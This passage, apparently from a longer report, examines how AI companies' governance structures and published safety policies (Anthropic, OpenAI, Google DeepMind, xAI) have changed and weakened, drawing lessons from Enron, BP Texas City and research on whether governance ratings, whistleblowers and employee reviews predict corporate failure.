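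Employees are an uncertain check on the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and they may know more about its models than the trustees do. But many also own ordinary shares, and they depend on the company for their jobs. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the directors, although they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees do have a vote, and they could use it to restrain the founders or to help the founders defeat the trust.

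The new structure therefore protects safety better against investors and less well against the founders. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is more likely to push for a dangerous release. Investors would be the obvious worry at most companies, but at Anthropic the founders decide how quickly to build more capable models, and they have argued that the company must stay at the frontier to influence how the industry develops. They could take a serious risk out of conviction, without pressure from investors.

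The balance will change again if the founders leave. Their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company. Ordinary shareholders will then choose the three directors outside the trust's control, and the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL reported. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

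### xAI's forgotten change of status

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. State records show that it had given up this status by 9 May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than fifteen months later, on 25 August 2025.

xAI did not announce that it had stopped being a benefit corporation. The records were available from the state, but few people checked them. While Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, even one of his lawyers described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing after the change, according to CNBC.

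The change probably had little effect on who could stop a launch, because Musk controlled xAI before and after it, and a public purpose would not have made its directors more independent of him. The company may have wanted fewer legal formalities. Still, dropping a public commitment without telling anyone is more likely at a company that doesn't take the commitment seriously. Outsiders who had checked the records would have had a mild warning more than a year before xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

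A journalist or advocacy group could cheaply order the charters of the leading private AI companies every few months and compare each with the last copy. This would have revealed xAI's change in the summer of 2024. It would not reveal changes to private shareholder or trust agreements, so a company's promise to publish those is worth more than another promise to keep its mission.

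## Changes and exceptions to a company's own safety rules

A company's charter sets out who holds power. AI companies usually use a separate safety policy to define when a model is too dangerous to release, much as older companies use a code of conduct for their rules on conflicts of interest. Managers and directors can usually amend these documents without asking shareholders, and can sometimes make a one-time exception without amending them.

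### How a rule binds and how it loosens

A binding rule needs a threshold, a required response, and someone to certify that the response has happened. Northlight's rule might read: "If a model can guide an untrained person through an attack on essential services, we will not release it until the head of safety certifies that our safeguards stop such requests." Anyone who saw the test results and the certificate could tell whether Northlight had followed it.

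Northlight's management could loosen it in at least five ways before 1 March:

| Change | What Northlight does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Releases this one model because a large customer is waiting | A line in the minutes |
| Softer verb | Replaces "will not release" with "may delay" | One changed word |
| Higher threshold | Applies the rule only to models that can carry out the attack alone | A new definition |
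| Condition about competitors | Drops the safeguards if a rival sells a similar model without them | A new clause, often in a footnote |
| Second document | Gives the regulator a shorter policy that leaves the rule out | Two policies that differ |

A waiver is the hardest of these for outsiders to detect, because the published policy stays the same. Any of the five can also be reasonable. For example, Northlight may find that its threshold covers harmless models, or that no existing safeguard could qualify for the certificate.

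### Enron's waivers

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with Enron, unless the chairman decided that this would not harm the company. In June 1999 the board approved an exception that let the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run LJM1, a partnership that would do business with Enron. The board approved another exception that October for the much larger LJM2, and a third a year later for a partnership that never started operating. Management argued that a buyer who already knew Enron's assets could close deals faster and more cheaply than an outsider.

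The directors understood that Fastow would have interests on both sides of these deals, so they relied on controls. William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, joined the board in October 2001 to lead an investigation. His committee's report of February 2002, usually called the Powers report, describes what became of the controls:

| What the board expected | What the Powers report found |
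|---|---|
| The chief accountant, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Rick Buy, would review every deal | Neither examined the deals as closely as the board had intended |
| Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, would also approve them | His signature was missing from many approval sheets, and he did not respond when a company lawyer asked for it |
| Fastow would not negotiate for Enron | People who reported to him did |
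| A board committee would review the deals each year | Its reviews were brief and relied on what management presented |

Enron made more than 20 deals with the two partnerships in about two years. Late in 1999 it sold them interests in seven assets and later bought back five. The partnerships made money even on assets that seemed to have lost value. Fastow gained at least $30 million.

Powers and his colleagues, a committee of Enron's own board, blamed management for carrying out the controls badly, but also thought Fastow's conflict of interest was too fundamental for controls to fix. Belonging to the board may have made them less critical of the directors than the Senate subcommittee was five months later.

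Enron's waiver replaced a ban that took almost no effort to maintain with a system in which busy executives had to review each deal and challenge a powerful colleague. The vote took one meeting, but the conditions required years of work that nobody made sure was done. From 1999, footnotes in Enron's financial reports disclosed that it was dealing with partnerships run by a senior officer. An attentive reader had more than two years' warning about the conflict of interest, but could not have learned that the controls were failing.

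An AI company could report exceptions to its safety rules after it grants them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), for example, requires the company's regular risk reports to cover noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described.

### Comparing two versions of a clause

Companies change published rules more often than they announce waivers, and anyone can compare the old and new versions. The easiest method is to pick one duty, find it in both versions and answer the same questions about each.

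Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Both versions deal with safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. One clause covers what happens to a safety case after Google writes it.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
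| Must Google update it? | Yes | No |
| What leads to an update? | Testers attacking the model, or new thinking about threats | Monitoring after release |
| Who decides? | Nobody has to, since the update is required | Whoever judges it necessary |
| What would show a breach? | A safety case that Google never updated | Almost nothing |

Every line of the new clause is softer. The wording given here comes from a comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' safety policies by the AI risk group SaferAI. The study also found several other changes that softened Google's policy. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that would review risks, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The new version also lets Google take account of how little risk its model adds to the risk from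 competitors' models.

Google also removed a number from its threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research. Version 2.0 gave twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". If research were moving at 2.2 times the 2020–2024 pace, a reader could reasonably say that Google had crossed the version 2.0 threshold, but would have to argue about what counts as substantial under version 3.0.

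Version 3.0 was stricter in other places. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and paid more attention to models that Google uses internally. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. But they found no clear justification for the softer clauses, so outsiders can't tell whether Google softened them because it had learned something or just because it wanted more freedom.

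Google's AI principles changed more visibly. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. Its new principles call for human oversight, respect for international law and human rights, and benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Two executives explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Some people find this a good reason, but the new principles are harder for outsiders to check, because it is easier to find out whether Google is building a weapon than whether it has weighed benefits and risks properly.

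xAI's revision of August 2025 went further. According to Stelling and colleagues, it replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. An earlier promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases became "we may notify". However, xAI had labelled the earlier text a draft, so it could fairly say that it had never adopted those promises in final form.

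### Telling a correction from a retreat

Four questions help decide whether a change to a safety rule is an honest correction. Did it come shortly before a release it affected? Did it make the rule easier or harder to meet? Did the company explain it? Did anyone outside management approve it?

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that the short interval led to rushed tests. This was probably a correction rather than a retreat, because Anthropic reported the breach itself, the delay was trivial, and the explanation makes sense. Still, missing a deadline and then doubling it looks like a retreat, and the extension was large for a delay of three days.

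A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to defend. Its policy required stricter security against theft for more dangerous models. This standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but on 14 May the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

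Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that no external body could object to the change or demand a justification.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often discover that a requirement is unrealistic only when they have to meet it. Anthropic's engineers may have looked closely at the footnote for the first time that spring. The company could have removed most of the doubt by keeping the old standard for this launch and admitting it fell short, or by having an independent reviewer confirm that the old standard was unnecessary.

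### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the industry's first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace the main changes:

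| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Anthropic pauses development and release | Anthropic promises to delay only in situations that depend on its competitors |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and does more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
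| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | A written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such duty; the next threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Reports | On particular models | On overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only internally |

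Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until it could make the argument too.

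Neither of Anthropic's promises applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to release is likely to be greatest. In the second situation, a single careless competitor frees Anthropic from its promise. The company clarified in April that it could still choose to pause in other cases, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a crossing was weak evidence for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company alone might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, the research institute RAND considered its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made the later requirements loose enough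 to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the change reflected heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission could force an expensive pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can describe a risk as high and still proceed. If its main justification for proceeding is that it adds little to the risk from competitors, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

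In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Mowshowitz added that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For example, someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause can't easily undo two years of helping it build better models.

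Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Besides the footnote about competitors, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use temporary measures if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they also note that it did not correct people who thought the promise was binding. Anthropic benefited from that belief for more than two years, so the critics have a stronger case about its honesty than about how much safety the old text provided.

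The change scores fairly well on explanation and less well on the other three questions. Anthropic loosened most of its commitments about future models, although it kept its existing safeguards and added new reports. Its board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of board seats.

On 10 February, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the company removed that threshold. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had already covered some of what the written case for safety would have contained, but the company still removed a requirement just as it was about to apply.

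On balance this was a retreat, but Anthropic explained it openly. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that the company would not keep. They would have liked more commitments that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. Either would have put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why the company left them out.

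### Smaller revisions from April to July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, not always in the same direction. Version 3.2, from April, made oversight more independent by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed employees' access to the reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular security clearance would see the full text. Now the company must show it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. If 4,000 employees had regular clearance (an invented figure), the minimum of 200 would be 5% of them, and that percentage would shrink as the company grew.

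This matters because Anthropic had presented its staff as a check on the public version, since they could complain if it left out something important. Two hundred readers may be enough for that if they include people who are likely to object. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic also redefined its threshold for AI-accelerated research in July. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress at the usual pace in one year. If effective computing power usually grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

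In the July version, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This made the threshold harder to meet at a sensitive time, since METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue.

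Anthropic then declared that it had met the threshold, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading. The declaration rested on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

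| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could therefore have missed one of its most important safety statements.

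The declaration counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wrote the threshold so that it would never be reached. The company chose to rely on forecasts when it did not have to, even though the news was awkward just before a share sale. But declaring the threshold met was also much less demanding than under the old policy, which would have required protection against theft by hostile states at a similar point. Anthropic now has to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its critical AI development work and test its models more systematically, with outside review of its reports. These measures are useful, but none requires it to slow down.

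In theory, Anthropic could still be required to delay. The threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of a highly capable model, so Anthropic may now meet one of the two conditions for delaying when it is in the lead. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which almost nobody could provide with OpenAI and Google close behind.

In June, Anthropic favoured a pause if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz similarly interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own.

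On 18 November, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

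The number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's governance, since few signers can have seen how it makes decisions. The signers also disagreed, with some wanting AI development to go faster. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, since anyone can check it against the company's own documents. Anthropic would answer that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Its policy scored highest of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues, but with only 34%, and having the best policy in the industry doesn't mean a company is safe.

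### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's main safety policy is the Preparedness Framework, which it last revised in April 2025. Under that revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first and lists four main differences:

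| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | Not given these responsibilities |
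| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the second, weaker framework, which makes it the one that a state can most easily enforce. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size is small for OpenAI, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it more.

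The second framework did not repeal the first, which OpenAI was still following when it slowed work on Astra in August. Any company with good lawyers would also promise less in a document that can lead to fines than in a voluntary one, and Anthropic too has a separate document for its legal duties. Having two frameworks is therefore a mild warning sign on its own. It would become a serious one if OpenAI defended a disputed release by citing the second and ignoring the first.

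A dispute in early 2026 shows how this could happen. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated its safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Three months later, it published the narrower framework. The company needed a document for the new laws anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the complaint influenced the text.

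OpenAI had also let the first framework go out of date. It had committed to reviewing the document at least once a year, but by September the text was 17 months old. The text still described the company as it was before the October 2025 restructuring, and did not mention the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release.

The most important gap in the April 2025 text was that it did not specify safeguards for critical models. OpenAI left them out because it planned to add them before any model became that dangerous, but Astra reached the critical level for cyberattacks first. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It resumed its largest training run ten days later, and it had still not published the update when the coalition Not For Private Gain reported in September. The coalition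 complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down, since it could have argued that Astra fell just short of the critical level. But its rule didn't specify the required response, so the safety committee had no standard to hold management to. The committee could only ask whether the new safeguards seemed good enough, and it was under pressure because the model was nearly ready to sell.

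The new safety requirements that OpenAI mentioned to Axios in November may fill this gap. Readers of any revised framework can first check whether it specifies the safeguards for a critical model in enough detail for an outside tester to tell if one is missing. They can also check whether OpenAI must still stop development until those safeguards exist, and whether the framework that California can enforce includes the same duty.

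## How well these signs predict failure

Most of the signs described so far come from investigations of companies that had already failed. After a bankruptcy or a crash, investigators can usually find ignored warnings, overruled staff and directors with possible conflicts of interest. To learn whether these signs predict failure, someone also has to look for them at companies that didn't fail, which investigators rarely have a reason to do.

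### Enron's board before and after the collapse

Johnson (2002) wrote in the Washington Post that Chief Executive magazine had named Enron's board one of the five best in the United States two years earlier. The magazine praised the directors' credentials and attendance.

The award was less authoritative than it sounds. Robert Lear, a former chief executive of a brewery, and Boris Yavitz, a former business school dean, produced the magazine's ranking. In the following year's edition, Chief Executive's *America's Best & Worst Boards*, they admitted that it was hard to tell from a company's filings how independent its board was, and that they could not go into the boardroom. They had therefore begun to pay more attention to structure, such as whether the board had a governance committee and written principles. They named General Motors' board one of that year's five best because of the company's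 investor website. The five worst included Lucent's and Xerox's, but both companies' troubles were already public.

Ackert, Khayati and Tompkins (2023), in *Characteristics of a Rubber Stamp Board*, reviewed the minutes of Enron's board from 1997 to 2001 and found that 99.5% of votes by the board and its executive committee passed unanimously and without any change to management's proposal.

Boards usually settle disagreements before they vote, so without the same count for sound companies, nobody can tell whether Enron's figure was unusual. For this reason, Ackert and colleagues call a board a rubber stamp only if it also approved something that looked like a bad idea at the time. They asked 94 business students to vote, as imaginary directors, on a partnership like Andrew Fastow's with no controls, and 84% rejected it or postponed the decision. Enron's directors had a harder task, because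 they had crowded agendas and admired the executives making the proposals.

Other facts in the same study would have reassured an observer. Enron's directors often questioned managers in meetings. In 2000 the median director owned nearly $1.8 million of Enron's shares, about three times the figure for a large sample of American companies, and so had a strong financial reason to be careful. The board and its committees rejected or abandoned only four proposals in five years, but three of those were in the last four months before the bankruptcy, so anyone counting refusals would have thought the board was getting stronger.

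The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compiled a chart of more than a dozen warnings that Enron's directors received over three years. It begins in February 1999, when the audit committee heard that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". The chart is good evidence of what the directors knew, but weaker evidence that such warnings predict collapse, because auditors may give similar warnings to many aggressive companies that survive, and the investigators already knew which warnings had mattered.

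Knowing an outcome changes people's judgment even when they try to ignore it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war ended, and they judged that ending more likely than people who read the same account without being told.

### Governance ratings

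After Enron, investors wanted to spot bad boards in advance, and several firms sold them governance scores. The best known of these firms was Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). *Good governance and the misleading myths of bad metrics* (Sonnenfeld, 2004) reports that early in 2003, ISS rated the governance of HealthSouth, a hospital company, above that of 92.3% of its industry peers. ISS praised HealthSouth's large majority of independent directors and their attendance. Within months the company was at the centre of a huge accounting scandal.

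Sonnenfeld also lists admired companies, such as UPS and Southwest Airlines, that another rating firm had scored below average. But a critic who looks for a rating firm's mistakes will always find some, just as an investigator finds warnings at a failed company, so a fair test has to include every company with a rating.

In *Rating the Ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) tested whether companies with better scores on four commercial ratings at the end of 2005 later had fewer earnings restatements (corrections to published results) and fewer class-action lawsuits. They ran each comparison twice, once with the rating alone and once allowing for other differences between companies, such as size.

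| Rating | Main basis | Companies rated | Did better scores predict fewer restatements? | Did they predict fewer lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | Patterns in the company's accounts | 6,714 | Yes | Yes |
| ISS | Board structure, pay and takeover defences | 5,059 | No | No |
| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | Hundreds of yes-or-no questions about governance | 1,565 | Yes | Only after allowing for other differences |
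| The Corporate Library | Analysts' own judgment | 1,906 | No | Only before allowing for them |

The four rating firms barely agreed with one another. Ratings from ISS and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, but the correlations for the other five pairs were between about –0.01 and 0.08, which means those ratings were almost unrelated.

Even the ratings that helped predict failure helped only a little. Of 1,489 companies with a GMI score and enough other data, 108 later restated their earnings. A statistical model without the GMI score flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With the score added, the model flagged 240, and 28 of them did. That added 17 correct flags and 125 false alarms, so the share of flags that were correct rose only from about 11% to 12%. About 7% of all the companies restated, so flagged companies were only somewhat more likely than average to do so.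 Daines and colleagues also tested the model on the same companies they had used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

Adding Audit Integrity's score to a similar model identified nine more companies that went on to face lawsuits, but also produced 28 more false alarms. Daines and colleagues calculated that this would be worthwhile if missing a lawsuit was at least four times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio could be far higher for a dangerous AI model, which is a reason to act on weak signs as long as doing so takes little money or effort.

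In the journal version of the study, Daines and colleagues (2010) concluded that the ratings did not predict outcomes with the "precision or strength" that most of the firms claimed. Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010) reports that the best predictor was Audit Integrity's rating, which was built mainly on accounts. The other three were based mostly on how a company had arranged its board. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this, since accounts record some of what a company did rather than which committees it set up.

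A restatement is also an imperfect measure of bad governance, because it happens only if someone finds the error. A strong audit committee might uncover an error that a weak one would never have looked for.

### How much fraud stays hidden

This problem affects every study that compares companies caught in wrongdoing with the rest, because some of the rest are guilty too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many companies commit fraud without being caught.

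About a fifth of large listed American companies used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2001. After Enron collapsed, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and their own staff examined them much more closely. Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If so, any extra fraud that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

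On the measures that suit this method best, about three times as much misconduct came to light at Andersen's former clients as elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues therefore estimate that only about a third of frauds are normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Some frauds must have gone undetected even under the extra scrutiny, so the true fraction is probably lower. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though this estimate is based on alleged frauds, nearly all of which ended in settlements.

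The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies is the weakest step, given what happened at Enron. Dyck and colleagues defend it with earlier research that found Andersen's audits no worse than its rivals'. If its clients were more dishonest, the estimated share of fraud that is normally caught is too low.

Undetected fraud makes a good sign look a little weaker than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, 33 get caught, and a certain sign appears at 60% of the guilty companies and 20% of the honest ones. The 967 uncaught companies include 67 guilty ones, so the sign appears at about 23% of them instead of 20%. A researcher who treated them all as honest would calculate that the sign is 2.6 times as common among guilty companies, when it is actually three times as common.

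The error is much worse if the sign affects who gets caught. Companies with outspoken employees may be no more dishonest than others but more likely to be caught, which would make outspoken employees look like a sign of fraud.

Employees reveal a lot of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined who had exposed frauds at large American companies. In this early version of the study, employees revealed 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%.

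They also found that employees came forward more often in frauds against the government, where a whistleblower can earn a share of the money recovered. The rewards did not increase frivolous suits. Most safety concerns at an AI company carry no comparable reward.

### Employee reviews

If employees often know about misconduct early, their complaints might predict it. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, tested this with anonymous employer reviews on Glassdoor. According to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, they collected reviews of more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016 and used an algorithm to find which of about 11,500 words tended to precede violations. Their measure could give at least a year's warning, and it tracked the misconduct at Wells Fargo, a bank whose staff opened about two million fake accounts.

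Few of the words refer to a crime. Good Jobs First, which runs the violations database that Campbell and Shang used, quotes a list that includes "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict". The reviewers were mostly describing what it was like to work there, and may not have known about anything illegal.

A second study found a similar but small effect. Employees' overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*). The fall was mostly among older employees, likely managers and those working in the same state as the headquarters, all of whom probably knew more about the misconduct.

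A drop of that size can't be detected from a single review. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random review written during the misconduct would be lower than a random one from another time only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method therefore needs many reviews, which a large bank has. A safety team of 200 people might produce only a few dozen, and among 11,500 words, some will match later trouble by luck. For AI companies, a regular anonymous survey of safety staff would be much more useful. It would resemble Boeing's 2016 survey, but ask the same questions each year and have its results published promptly.

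### Texas City

Engineers who work with dangerous chemicals have argued about warning signs for longer than people in AI have. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, which means the prevention of large leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and sprains, and the precautions that prevent those, such as wearing gloves and holding handrails, don't stop a tower from overflowing. BP's injury rates had been improving, and its executives wrongly took this as evidence that the refineries were under control.

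More relevant signs were available. In the ten years before the explosion, the equipment that released the liquid had let out dangerous amounts of flammable vapour at least eight times, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. In January 2005, consultants who surveyed workers for the refinery reported that many feared a catastrophe.

The Baker panel recommended that BP track both leading and lagging indicators. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote a book about the accident, objected in a 2009 article, *Thinking about Process Safety Indicators*, that the panel and others used these labels inconsistently. A small leak, for example, is a lagging indicator of poor maintenance and a leading indicator of an explosion. Hopkins thought companies would learn more by measuring how well each safeguard was working. A company can count the failures of a safeguard that fails often enough,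 but it has to test one that rarely fails, for example by triggering alarms and counting how many work. Other safety researchers defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators because it reminds managers to act before anyone gets hurt.

Hopkins's approach works well for safety governance. A committee is a safeguard, and one measure of whether it works is how long bad news takes to reach it. Northlight's committee could have someone slip a fake alarming test result into the normal reports once or twice a year, and then count the days until it arrived. If it never arrived, the committee would have learned, with very little effort, that serious warnings can fail to reach it.

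Outsiders have less access to this kind of evidence. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, from major releases down to how well staff maintain the safeguards. The institute intends the top two tiers, which cover accidents, for public reporting, and the bottom two, which contain most of the early warnings, mainly for use inside the company.

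### Adding up several signs

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have safety governance that is being hollowed out, and that a certain sign appears at 60% of those companies and 20% of the sound ones. Two other signs appear at the same rates. Within each group, the three signs are independent, so a company with one sign is no more likely to have the others. These figures are invented, and they are fairly generous estimates of how well the signs distinguish the two groups.

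| Signs that an observer checks for and finds | Hollowed-out companies with all of them | Sound companies with all of them | Chance that such a company is hollowed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Two | 18 | 38 | 32% |
| Three | 11 | 8 | 59% |

A single sign almost triples the probability that a company's safety governance is being hollowed out, but 190 of the 220 companies that show it are sound. Three signs together make hollowing out more likely than not, though about four in ten companies with all three are still sound.

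Signs that an observer looks for and doesn't find are also evidence. In this example, each missing sign halves the odds, because 40% of hollowed-out companies lack it and 80% of sound ones do. If an observer checks for all three signs and finds only one, the probability is about 4%, slightly lower than before the check. Critics who publish a list of warning signs at a company should also list the signs they looked for and didn't find, because with a long enough checklist they could find two or three at almost any company.

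The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 10% of companies were being hollowed out, the same as Dyck and colleagues' estimate for fraud, two signs would raise the probability to 50% and three to 75%. Nobody knows the right figure for AI companies, so two people can agree about every sign and still reach very different conclusions.

Real signs are also often weaker than these. The research on directors who leave unexpectedly suggested a ratio of about 1.2, compared with three in the example. The flags in Daines and colleagues' model with the GMI score were about 1.7 times as common among companies that restated as among those that didn't. One sign with a ratio of 1.7 raises a 5% probability to about 8%, and three independent ones raise it to only about 20%.

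### Signs with the same cause

These signs are rarely independent. Suppose a rival hires Northlight's head of safety with an enormous pay offer. Three colleagues follow, management merges the rest of the team into another, and the next safety report comes out late because its main author has left. A newspaper could report four signs, but all of them result from one job offer, and a sound company could have lost its head of safety the same way.

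In the earlier example, suppose that among companies with the first sign, the second appears at 80% of the hollowed-out ones and 60% of the sound ones. Seeing both signs then raises the probability that a company is hollowed out to 17%, compared with 32% if the signs were independent. If the third sign appears at 90% of the hollowed-out companies with the first two signs and 80% of the sound ones, seeing all three raises the probability to only 19%, rather than 59%.

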